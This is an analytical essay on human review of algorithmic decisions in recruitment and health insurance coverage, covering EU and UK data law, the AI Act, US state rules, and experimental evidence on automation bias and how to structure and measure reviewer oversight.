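Hiring tools often rank applicants instead of rejecting them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical sequence. Software extracts information from the CV and the job description, converts both into a form it can compare, scores and ranks the applicants, and produces a shortlist. Recruiters then make the final decision.

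Suppose 200 people apply for one job. The recruiter reads from the top of the ranking, finds enough good candidates by number 40, and stops. A woman with a two-year career gap is number 55, but she would have been number 30 if the ranking had not penalized the gap. She gets an email saying that the position has been filled. Nobody rejected her, and the records will truthfully show that a human made every decision in the process.

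A rule that a human must approve every rejection does not help an applicant ranked too low for the recruiter to reach, because there is no rejection to approve. The employer has to count an unread application as an adverse decision. It should record where the recruiter stopped reading and have the recruiter read a random sample of the applications below that point. If a sample of twenty includes several people the recruiter would have interviewed, the ranking is faulty.

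### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

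One way around this is a perfunctory human check. Another is for the company that produces a score to say that somebody else makes the decision.

That argument reached the EU's Court of Justice in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked what information it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the decisions.

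The CJEU (2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's decision counted, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its method and the bank generally didn't know it. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anybody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

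The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, reads the judgment as extending Article 22 to companies that supply scores. The case was about credit, but the reasoning seems to fit any score that its recipients nearly always follow, and the CJEU mentioned online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision the article covers. If the invented vendor operates in the EU, it could no longer rely on the answer that its customers make their own hiring decisions.

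The ruling gives less guidance on token approval. It doesn't specify how often a bank must depart from the score to avoid drawing strongly on it. Green reports that European and UK regulators have said human involvement must be meaningful, and that people who agree with the system too often may not count as meaningfully involved. But frequent agreement is poor evidence of token approval, because recruiters should nearly always agree with a very good tool. Regulators need to know whether those recruiters would have disagreed with a bad one.

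Article 22 may change because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The campaigner Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that they would weaken the contract exception. If "necessary" depends on how a company has designed its service, a company can make automation necessary by building its business around it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position but the European Parliament has not yet done so. The present Article 22 applies until they agree on a text.

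The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK's Article 22 with provisions that generally allow organisations to make significant decisions without a human, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention afterwards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so token approval doesn't exempt a decision from these rules.

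### AI Act Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act doesn't require a human to make the decision. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.

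One criticism of this division is that providers must design oversight that deployers are barely required to carry out. Article 26 doesn't specify how many cases the overseer must examine or how long she should have for each, and it doesn't require anyone to measure what she catches. A vendor could supply an excellent interface with clear reasons and an override button, and the employer could then give one well-trained recruiter 8,000 files to review with ten seconds for each.

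Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues for reading the two articles together so that each binds both parties. He says that requiring oversight from only one party would defeat the purpose of the rules. He admits that some lawyers think Article 14 binds only developers and that it isn't yet clear who is right. His reading fits the Act's purpose, but it stretches wording addressed to designers. The duty to provide "necessary support" is probably a better basis for a complaint against the employer, because ten seconds per file hardly seems enough support for anyone.

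Deployers who want to oversee a system may also struggle to do so. Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model, and find that gaps in technical information can carry down the supply chain and make it hard for the deployer to oversee the system at all. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's approach ill-suited to AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. If an agent gathers an applicant's records, questions her and writes the summary, a recruiter who checks only the summary can't know what the agent failed to ask.

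These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems, so nobody has tested either reading in court.

### Clinicians and health coverage in the United States

American health insurance law mostly follows the second arrangement, in which a human reviews refusals. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a US health policy research organisation, finds few federal rules specifically about AI in this area, though Medicare Advantage has some. Under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, which came too late to apply to Lokken's original refusal, a plan deciding whether care is medically necessary can't rely on an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity.

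States have gone further. By April 2026, nine had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to a KFF count reported by Digital Health Insights. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes continued legislation this year. California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials*, it forbids insurers to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity unless a licensed physician with relevant expertise reviews and decides the case. The statute also accepts other licensed health professionals who are competent in the clinical issue. KFF adds that California insurers must periodically assess their tools and revise them for accuracy.

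Iowa's law, in force since July 2026, is weaker. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, it lets AI do the initial review and only forbids using AI as the *sole* basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. A physician who glances at the AI's recommendation and agrees has arguably supplied a second basis.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on the same day, tries to close that gap by regulating how reviewers reach their decision. Mondaq quotes its requirement that medical directors use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Washington's SB 5395, in force since 11 June, lists what the reviewer must consider. According to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, the list includes the patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendation and the individual circumstances. A rule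 like Washington's is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the reviewer opened the clinical history more easily than whether her judgment was independent.

These protections have large gaps. KFF says that federal law generally exempts employers' self-insured health plans, which cover most workers insured through an employer, from state insurance rules. Nearly all the state laws cover only judgments about medical necessity, so an insurer may be able to refuse a service that the plan excludes without a clinician's review. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, although it says that states should keep general powers to protect consumers. It is uncertain whether requirements for clinician review would survive such a law.

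Colorado took a broader approach with a 2024 law on AI in many kinds of important decisions. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the law as covering health care decisions, with protections against bias, disclosure requirements and a right to appeal. Legislators have since postponed it, first from February to June 2026, and its text has remained in dispute, so anyone relying on it will need to check which version is in force.

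The federal government is running its own trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, which started in six states in January 2026 and is due to last six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services in traditional Medicare, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers these services prone to fraud or waste. CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay.

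The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants to see how that works in practice. Mondaq reports that the group asked for records in January and sued CMS in March, alleging that the agency had not answered. The suit seeks documents on the model's design, safeguards and results, but doesn't try to stop the pilot. The group alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below those in Medicare Advantage, and that the companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from refused care.

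CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a low approval rate doesn't prove that the refusals are wrong. The payment terms are more worrying, because a clinician who is free to disagree with the software may still work for a company that earns more when she agrees with it. Patients would learn much more from published figures on how often clinicians overrule a recommended refusal, and how often appeals against the remaining refusals succeed, than from an assurance that a clinician is involved.

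### Green's objection

Green thinks most rules of this kind do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen require human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Because everyone assumes they can, the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use.

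One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but relying on judges' discretion let it approve the program without resolving them.

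In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers for a sloppy investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Giving officers a tool with that error rate would not be sensible, however carefully they used it.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify in writing their decision to use an algorithm before using it. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency would assess how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Assessing trustworthiness would require rigorous tests and access to the algorithm's code and data.

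| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly the algorithm | Human by default, algorithm only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Human by default, algorithm only if research shows a benefit | Human alone |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also prove that the combination works. Green suggests starting with experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who will use the tool. The agency must keep monitoring after launch. It must also publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve surveillance technology before a department can use it.

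Most of this would suit a private deployer. Before using the tool to reject anyone, the invented employer could give recruiters a few hundred old applications with known outcomes and see whether they correct the tool's mistakes. The independent auditor and a group representing applicants could examine the results, since the employer has no city council to approve them. It would be hard to justify using nH Predict on Green's terms, because UnitedHealthcare has fought to keep its code, data and rules confidential.

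The proposal has a drawback that Green somewhat underplays. It requires evidence that the algorithm performs well, but no such evidence about the people the algorithm would replace, who may be worse. Green does say that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean keeping things as they are, but in practice it often will, at least for a while.

### When a weak check is better than none

Some human check may still be better than none. Even Green doesn't want to remove people and leave the algorithms alone, and he cites a study in which staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A recruiter who catches one in five of 600 wrong rejections still gets 120 people an interview.

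That is correct if the tool stays the same. But suppose the employer feels reassured by the recruiter and buys a cheaper tool, which wrongly rejects 800 suitable people instead of 600. She catches 160 and 640 remain, so applicants are worse off than with the better tool and no recruiter. In general, if a reviewer catches a share *d* of the mistakes, the check helps only if the organisation accepts fewer than 1/(1 − *d*) times as many mistakes from the tool because of it. If the reviewer catches 20%, a 25% increase in mistakes cancels the benefit. At 80%, the tool would have to make five times as many mistakes to cancel it.

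The reply holds when the tool will be used anyway and the only question is whether someone looks at its output. If an insurer already relies on an estimate, the patient is better off having a hurried physician review it than having nobody do so. Green's objection holds when a tool is approved because a person is supposed to check its output, as in *Loomis*, or when its flaws are left unrepaired for that reason.

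The direction in which a reviewer can change a decision also matters. Much of Green's evidence comes from judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them, often treating black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. A reviewer who can only turn refusals into approvals can't refuse a patient or applicant whom the tool recommended approving. A weak check is therefore easier to defend if it can only overturn refusals. The reviewer can still play favourites when choosing which refusals to overturn, and in hiring, her favourites may take somebody else's place.

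### Choosing for the two cases

For an insurer, the choice is fairly simple. Refusals are few and wrong ones do serious harm, so a clinician should decide every one. Reducing, delaying or ending ongoing care should count as a refusal, and payment for that care should continue until the clinician has decided. Someone should also review a sample of approvals for treatments that can injure patients.

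The employer could do better than reading all its rejections. Suppose it spends 80 hours on the paired test and getting the career-gap penalty removed, which deals with 150 of the mistakes. Recruiters then read the 2,000 applications nearest the cut-off, where they can correct another 250. If half of the remaining 200 suitable applicants appeal, recruiters can correct 100 more. All this, plus checking a sample of 400 rejections and the appeals from unsuitable applicants, takes about 620 hours. That is less than half the time needed to read every rejection, and it covers 500 of the 600 mistakes.

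About 7,000 people would get a rejection that no human had read. In the UK, the employer could probably do this if it provided the required safeguards and the tool used no sensitive data. In the EU, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The employer would have to get explicit consent from people who badly want a job, find a law that authorises the practice, or argue that it can't hire without automatic rejections, even though one more recruiter could read all the applications in eight months.

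## Making the review able to catch errors

Of the 500 mistakes that the employer's plan covers, 350 depend on a recruiter opening the file, seeing that the tool was wrong and saying so. A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of a tool's wrong outputs that she catches and corrects. At a rate of 20%, 70 of the 350 applicants get an interview, and at 80%, 280 do. The rate depends on her own care and on her employer's decisions, such as how long she has for each file and what she sees before she makes up her mind.

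### How a review fails

A recruiter who never read the file leaves the same record, a click on "reject", as one who read it twice but lacked the one fact that mattered. Both failures are common, and they need different remedies.

| Failure | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer accepts the output without checking, or against her own evidence | She gets a file wrong that she gets right when she can't see the output |
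| Anchoring | She forms her own view but starts from the tool's score and stays too close to it | Her rating of the same file changes when the score beside it changes |
| Fatigue | She reads less of each file as the day goes on | Time per file and corrections both fall towards the end of a shift |
| Rare errors | After hundreds of correct outputs she stops expecting a wrong one | She catches a kind of error when it is common and misses it when it is rare |
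| Missing information | The fact that would change the decision isn't in the file | She reads carefully and confirms, and the mistake comes out only when the applicant writes in |
| Fear of overriding | She thinks the tool is wrong but expects trouble if she says so | She disagrees in conversation but not in the log |

Hiding the score from a recruiter until she has formed her own view might keep her from anchoring on it. Once she has anchored, telling her to check properly won't help much, because she believes she has already done so.

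As a tool improves, its errors become rarer and harder to catch. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for EU institutions, describes how people who monitor systems that seldom fail lose vigilance. In the invented rejection pile, about one file in 13 is a mistake. If the vendor improves the tool until only one in 100 is, the recruiter has to confirm 99 correct rejections and still read the hundredth file as though it might be wrong.

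A manager can make reviewers afraid to override a system even without doubting their judgment. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

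### Screening CVs with a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, report an experiment on whether people correct a biased hiring tool. Through an online survey platform, they recruited 528 people in the United States who were members of the public, not professional recruiters. Each person saw a job description and five CVs and chose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes, or about one minute for each qualified CV.

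In the first round, participants worked alone. In the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. The severely biased version recommended candidates from only one group.

Three interviews can't be split evenly between two groups, so the researchers counted how often a participant's choice favoured the white candidates. For high-status jobs, participants working alone favoured them 49% of the time, which is almost no bias. This rose to 75% with a tool that moderately favoured white candidates and 90% with one that recommended only white candidates. When the tool was biased against white candidates, the figures were 25% and 9%. Under moderate bias, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the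 tool's. Participants resisted severe bias somewhat, but this moved the result by only 9 to 15 percentage points.

Participants who rated the tool's recommendations as poor still shifted towards them under some conditions, and so did those who said the recommendations hadn't been important to them.

The study's best-known practical suggestion is an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations. An employer shouldn't rely on such a test to fix its reviews, because the evidence for it is weak. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants took the test first, but in the paper this drop is a trend, and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant. Where the candidates were white and Asian, the change came from participants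 choosing Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs.

Because the four qualified candidates were equally good, no choice among them was a mistake. The experiment shows how readily people follow a tool when candidates are equal, and how a bias that is invisible in any one decision can survive human review and appear in the totals. It doesn't show how often people would accept the rejection of a clearly better applicant. The analysis also excluded the 345 trials, out of 2,300, in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. That makes sense for measuring bias, but in real hiring the decisions of inattentive recruiters still count.

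In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

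About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which model they were using, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals working alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, so the warning and their own judgment together didn't stop the discrimination.

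Yet they followed neither model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that people followed the discriminatory model more when it matched their own preferences. This is hard to reconcile with their analysis, in which those preferences influenced choices equally with either model or with none.

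Wilson's participants copied the tool, while the professionals in the Commission's experiment mostly ignored it. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Wilson's participants had only the recommendation to distinguish four equal candidates, whereas the professionals had six characteristics to weigh and had stated their preferences beforehand. The results for applicants were still much the same, because outcomes in both experiments moved in the direction of the tool's bias.

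A reviewer can therefore disagree with a tool often and still fail to correct its mistakes. Suppose the hypothetical recruiter overturns 600 rejections, the same number the tool got wrong, but picks them more or less at random. She will restore 45 suitable applicants and 555 unsuitable ones.

The Commission's researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that nobody told them whether a decision had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

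### Clinicians given wrong advice

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) worry that clinicians rely too heavily on predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, they explore withholding selected predictions to keep bad advice from clinicians, and conclude that this can improve how well the clinician and the system perform together.

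The most quoted figure on automation bias comes from a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which Bauer (2026) cites in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* in an argument about the AI Act. In this crossover study, forty clinicians each looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans with and without AI, so researchers could compare each clinician's results under both conditions. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance.

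That is a share of errors, not of patients, and the clinicians' diagnoses improved overall with the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinician working alone gets 40 of 200 knees wrong. With the AI she gets 22 wrong, 12 that she would have got wrong anyway and 10 that she would have got right. The AI has prevented 28 errors and caused 10, or 45.5% of the 22 that remain. The hospital will reasonably keep the AI, but those ten patients would have been better off without it, and neither they nor the clinician can tell who they are.

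The study also identified a range of AI outputs that was especially likely to mislead. Hiding those outputs would cut automation bias by an estimated 41.7%, but this figure was calculated, not measured in a trial of clinicians working with the outputs hidden. Hiding outputs also requires knowing where the tool is weak, and an employer that hasn't noticed the career-gap penalty wouldn't know which scores to hide.

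Senior reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion, but it still happens often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An insurer that hires very senior physicians as reviewers will therefore probably get fewer uncritical approvals, but it can't rely on seniority alone.

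Warnings and explanations have helped reviewers catch errors less than one might hope. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. It also describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but misled its users on the hard cases.

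*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a press summary, reports a randomised study of physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and common image-based explanations of the AI's output didn't undo the harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their choices got significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.

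An explanation can make a wrong output more persuasive by giving the reader something plausible to agree with, so the employer shouldn't count the reasons the tool gives for each score as a check on the tool. Seeing those reasons may still help the recruiter notice that the tool keeps deducting points for career gaps.

### Reviewers who do catch errors

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is somewhat more encouraging. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs, but this also suggests that clinicians rejected the reading about three times out of four.

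The child-welfare study that Green cites, by De-Arteaga and colleagues in 2020, supports the same conclusion, but the call screeners who overrode the algorithm's errors there could learn things from callers that the score didn't contain. The invented recruiter has the same CV that the tool has already processed, so unless she consults another source, she can only disagree about how to weigh it.

More recent research on recruiters suggests that people choose more fairly when they can look beyond a system's recommendations. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, compared candidate lists produced by recruiters, by an AI system and by the two together. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first worked through the recommended candidates and then searched for others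 by hand.

This finding is about the balance of men and women on a list, and a balanced list can still leave out suitable people. It still complicates the advice to judge before seeing the output, because the best results came from people who saw the recommendations first. But these recruiters could add anyone they liked, whereas a recruiter who can only confirm or overturn the tool's decision on one file can't use her own search to correct it.

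### What laboratory tasks can't show about real queues

In most of these experiments the tool was wrong far more often than a deployer would tolerate. Twelve of the last 40 mammogram suggestions were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, and in half of them the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. Frequent errors give participants a chance to become suspicious, so a reviewer whose tool is wrong once in 100 files may miss a larger share of the errors than these participants did.

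Other features of laboratory studies have the opposite effect. Participants won't meet the patient or have to defend the decision to a professional body. They usually can't phone a physiotherapist or ask for a missing document, as a good reviewer would to settle a doubtful case. Some habits also take longer to develop than an experiment lasts. Wilson's participants finished in about 25 minutes, so their results don't show how people review the three-hundredth file of the week, or how they respond when a manager starts commenting on how often they override the system.

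Employers also rarely learn whether they were right to reject an applicant, because they never see how that person would have done in the job. Researchers get around this by inventing candidates. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the CV study, told the University of Washington that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because the data is sensitive.

An employer can therefore infer little from the size of these effects about how often its own recruiters would detect errors. The direction of the effects is more dependable, because members of the public, human resources staff and specialist doctors shifted their decisions towards the tools' errors, even though the tools had quite different faults.

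### Setting up the reviewer's job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have the means to change the outcome (*causal power*), know enough to see that it needs changing (*epistemic access*), be in a fit state to act, for example not exhausted (*self-control*), and be trying to prevent harm (*fitting intentions*). The EDPS uses nearly the same list. A recruiter who has an override button but only ten seconds per file has causal power without epistemic access.

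Gaube and colleagues add that the error must be detectable at all, a condition that doesn't depend on the reviewer. They also separate detecting errors from the more ambitious aim of *synergy*, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Synergy requires the reviewer to leave correct outputs alone as well as change wrong ones. The recruiter who overturned 600 rejections at random would fail at both detection and synergy.

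**Judging first.** The recruiter reads the application, records her own view, and only then sees the tool's recommendation. If the two differ, she looks again or passes the file to a colleague. The EDPS suggests this order for work that isn't urgent, partly because the record then shows how often people abandon their own judgment for the machine's. But if recruiters review only the rejection pile, they know what the tool recommended before they open a file, so the employer has to mix in applications that the tool let through. It already plans to read the 1,000 files on either side of the cut-off, so it only has to shuffle them and hide the scores. An insurer's physician, who normally sees only proposed refusals, would need some approvals in her queue.

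The reviewer needs the whole application, including anything the applicant wrote in her own words, rather than the tool's summary. In insurance, this means the therapist's latest notes and telephone number. Lokken's insurer says its physicians decide on the patient's file, but even it would have to make sure the file was up to date on the day of the decision.

**Authority to override.** Permission to override isn't enough if using it leaves the reviewer worse off. Suppose confirming a rejection takes the recruiter 30 seconds, and overturning one requires a written justification that takes five minutes. The justifications would take her ten hours if she caught a fifth of the 600 mistakes and 40 hours if she caught four-fifths, so she would fall further behind by catching more of them. Requiring a short reason for both kinds of decision would remove the difference. Managers should also keep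 the number of overrides out of her appraisal, because the EDPS thinks people will use their authority only if they don't fear consequences, explicit or implicit. It adds that even the colours on a screen can nudge someone towards hasty acceptance.

**Training on known errors.** According to the EDPS, research has shown that direct exposure to a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions in a row served to establish the system's credibility, and training that shows only successes would presumably lead the recruiters to trust their tool in the same way. The employer should fix the faults it can and show recruiters real mistakes caused by the rest, such as a strong applicant whom the tool marked down for a career gap, or a CV whose dates it misread. It should repeat this training when an update introduces new mistakes.

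When errors are rare, reviewers need more continuous testing. Security staff who screen X-ray images sometimes use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The employer could add old applications with known outcomes to the queue in the same way, as long as no real applicant's result depends on them.

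**Protection from volume targets.** A volume target determines how much time a reviewer has for each file, whatever the official guidance recommends. A recruiter who must finish 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and sent out debt notices. Employees were supposed to validate the notices, but internal policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and many notices went out without a proper review. The alleged 1% target in the Lokken case would put pressure on the result of the review as well as its speed.

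Some of these choices have stronger evidence than others. "Not varied" in the table means none of the experiments above compared reviewers who had the condition with reviewers who didn't.

| Choice | What tests or field evidence there is | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | Not varied | EDPS |
| More time per case | Not varied, but recruiters who deliberated more produced fairer lists | EDPS, Gaube and colleagues |
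| Access to the full file | Not varied. Explanations of the output, a cheaper substitute, did poorly | EDPS, and Gaube and colleagues in general terms |
| Overriding without penalty | Not varied. The Polish job centres show what its absence can do | EDPS |
| Training on known errors | Tested elsewhere and helpful, according to the EDPS | EDPS. Gaube and colleagues recommend training in general |
| No volume targets | Not varied. Robodebt is a warning | EDPS, by way of that example |
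| Withholding outputs likely to mislead | Benefit estimated in the knee study and reported by Brown and colleagues | Neither |
| Warning that the tool is unreliable | Tested, and clinicians still followed wrong advice | EDPS, as part of training on the system's limits |

Most of the list therefore rests on field cases, general knowledge of how people work with machines, and common sense. The conditions are still worth adopting before trials are run, since giving a reviewer the file and the authority to act on it can hardly make her worse at finding mistakes. But the evidence is too weak to justify promising applicants that a review that meets every condition in the table will catch errors.

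### What the hours allow

Somebody has to decide how long a recruiter spends on each of the 8,000 recommended rejections, and that decision sets the cost of the review.

| Time per file | Hours for 8,000 files | What a recruiter can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 22 | Look at the score and click |
| 30 seconds | 67 | Skim the CV, or look for one known fault |
| 1 minute | 133 | Read a short CV once |
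| 6 minutes | 800 | Read the application, form a view, then compare it with the tool's |
| 10 minutes | 1,333 | Also check a doubtful fact and write down the reasons |

Sixty-seven hours is less than two weeks' work for one recruiter, and 800 hours is nearly five months'. In practice, the budget often determines the time per file. When the finance director approves two weeks of a recruiter's time, that limits the review to 30 seconds per file, whatever the oversight policy says. A recruiter can't judge first in 30 seconds, or read what an applicant wrote about her dead brother's business. At ten seconds, the employer has only *nominal review*, which is recorded approval with no real chance of changing the outcome.

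In four workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing their effort, such as by learning where the system was weak or looking closely at borderline marks.

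Whether concentrating the effort also corrects more mistakes depends on how many mistakes the chosen files contain and what share of them the recruiter catches. With 67 hours, she can skim all 8,000 files or spend six minutes on each of about 670. Suppose a careful reading catches 70% of the mistakes in the files she opens. If she picks the 670 at random, they will contain about 50 wrong rejections and she will correct 35. If she picks them from the 1,000 just below the cut-off, where a quarter of the rejections are wrong, they will contain about 167 and she will correct 117.

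Skimming everything puts all 600 mistakes in front of her, so she would need to detect only 6% of them to beat the random selection, but nearly 20% to beat the selection near the cut-off. Nobody knows whether she can manage 20% in 30 seconds per file. She probably can when the fault is one she knows about and can see at a glance, such as a career gap, but it seems unlikely when an applicant's strengths emerge only from reading the whole file. Skimming also makes her more likely to restore applicants carelessly. If she wrongly restores 3% of the unsuitable applicants, the employer has 222 extra interviews to hold.

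A small budget is therefore best spent on carefully reading the files where mistakes are concentrated, and quickly checking every file for faults that the employer has already identified but can't yet get the vendor to fix. The employer should keep the minutes per file constant and let the number of files vary. If it does the opposite, reviewers will spend less time on each file whenever a month is busy, even though nobody decided they should.

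An insurer has less excuse for a short review. If its tool proposes refusing 800 of 10,000 requests, giving a physician half an hour to review each proposed refusal takes 400 hours, or an average of 2.4 minutes per request. Physicians' time is expensive, but so is the care at stake. If there still aren't enough hours, the insurer can approve the remaining requests or keep paying for care until a physician is free. If it gives a physician only five minutes per patient, it can't claim that she decided the case.

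## Checking whether oversight works

An insurer that gives its physicians half an hour to review each refusal has made a real review possible, but it doesn't yet know whether they catch mistakes. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect a "human in the loop" is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it. For a system already in use, two rates provide most of that evidence.

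### Two rates

An organisation needs to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer catches, and the *wrongful override rate*, which is the share of the tool's correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The detection rate is not enough by itself, because a recruiter who restored every rejected applicant would catch 100% of the wrongful rejections but would also overturn every correct one.

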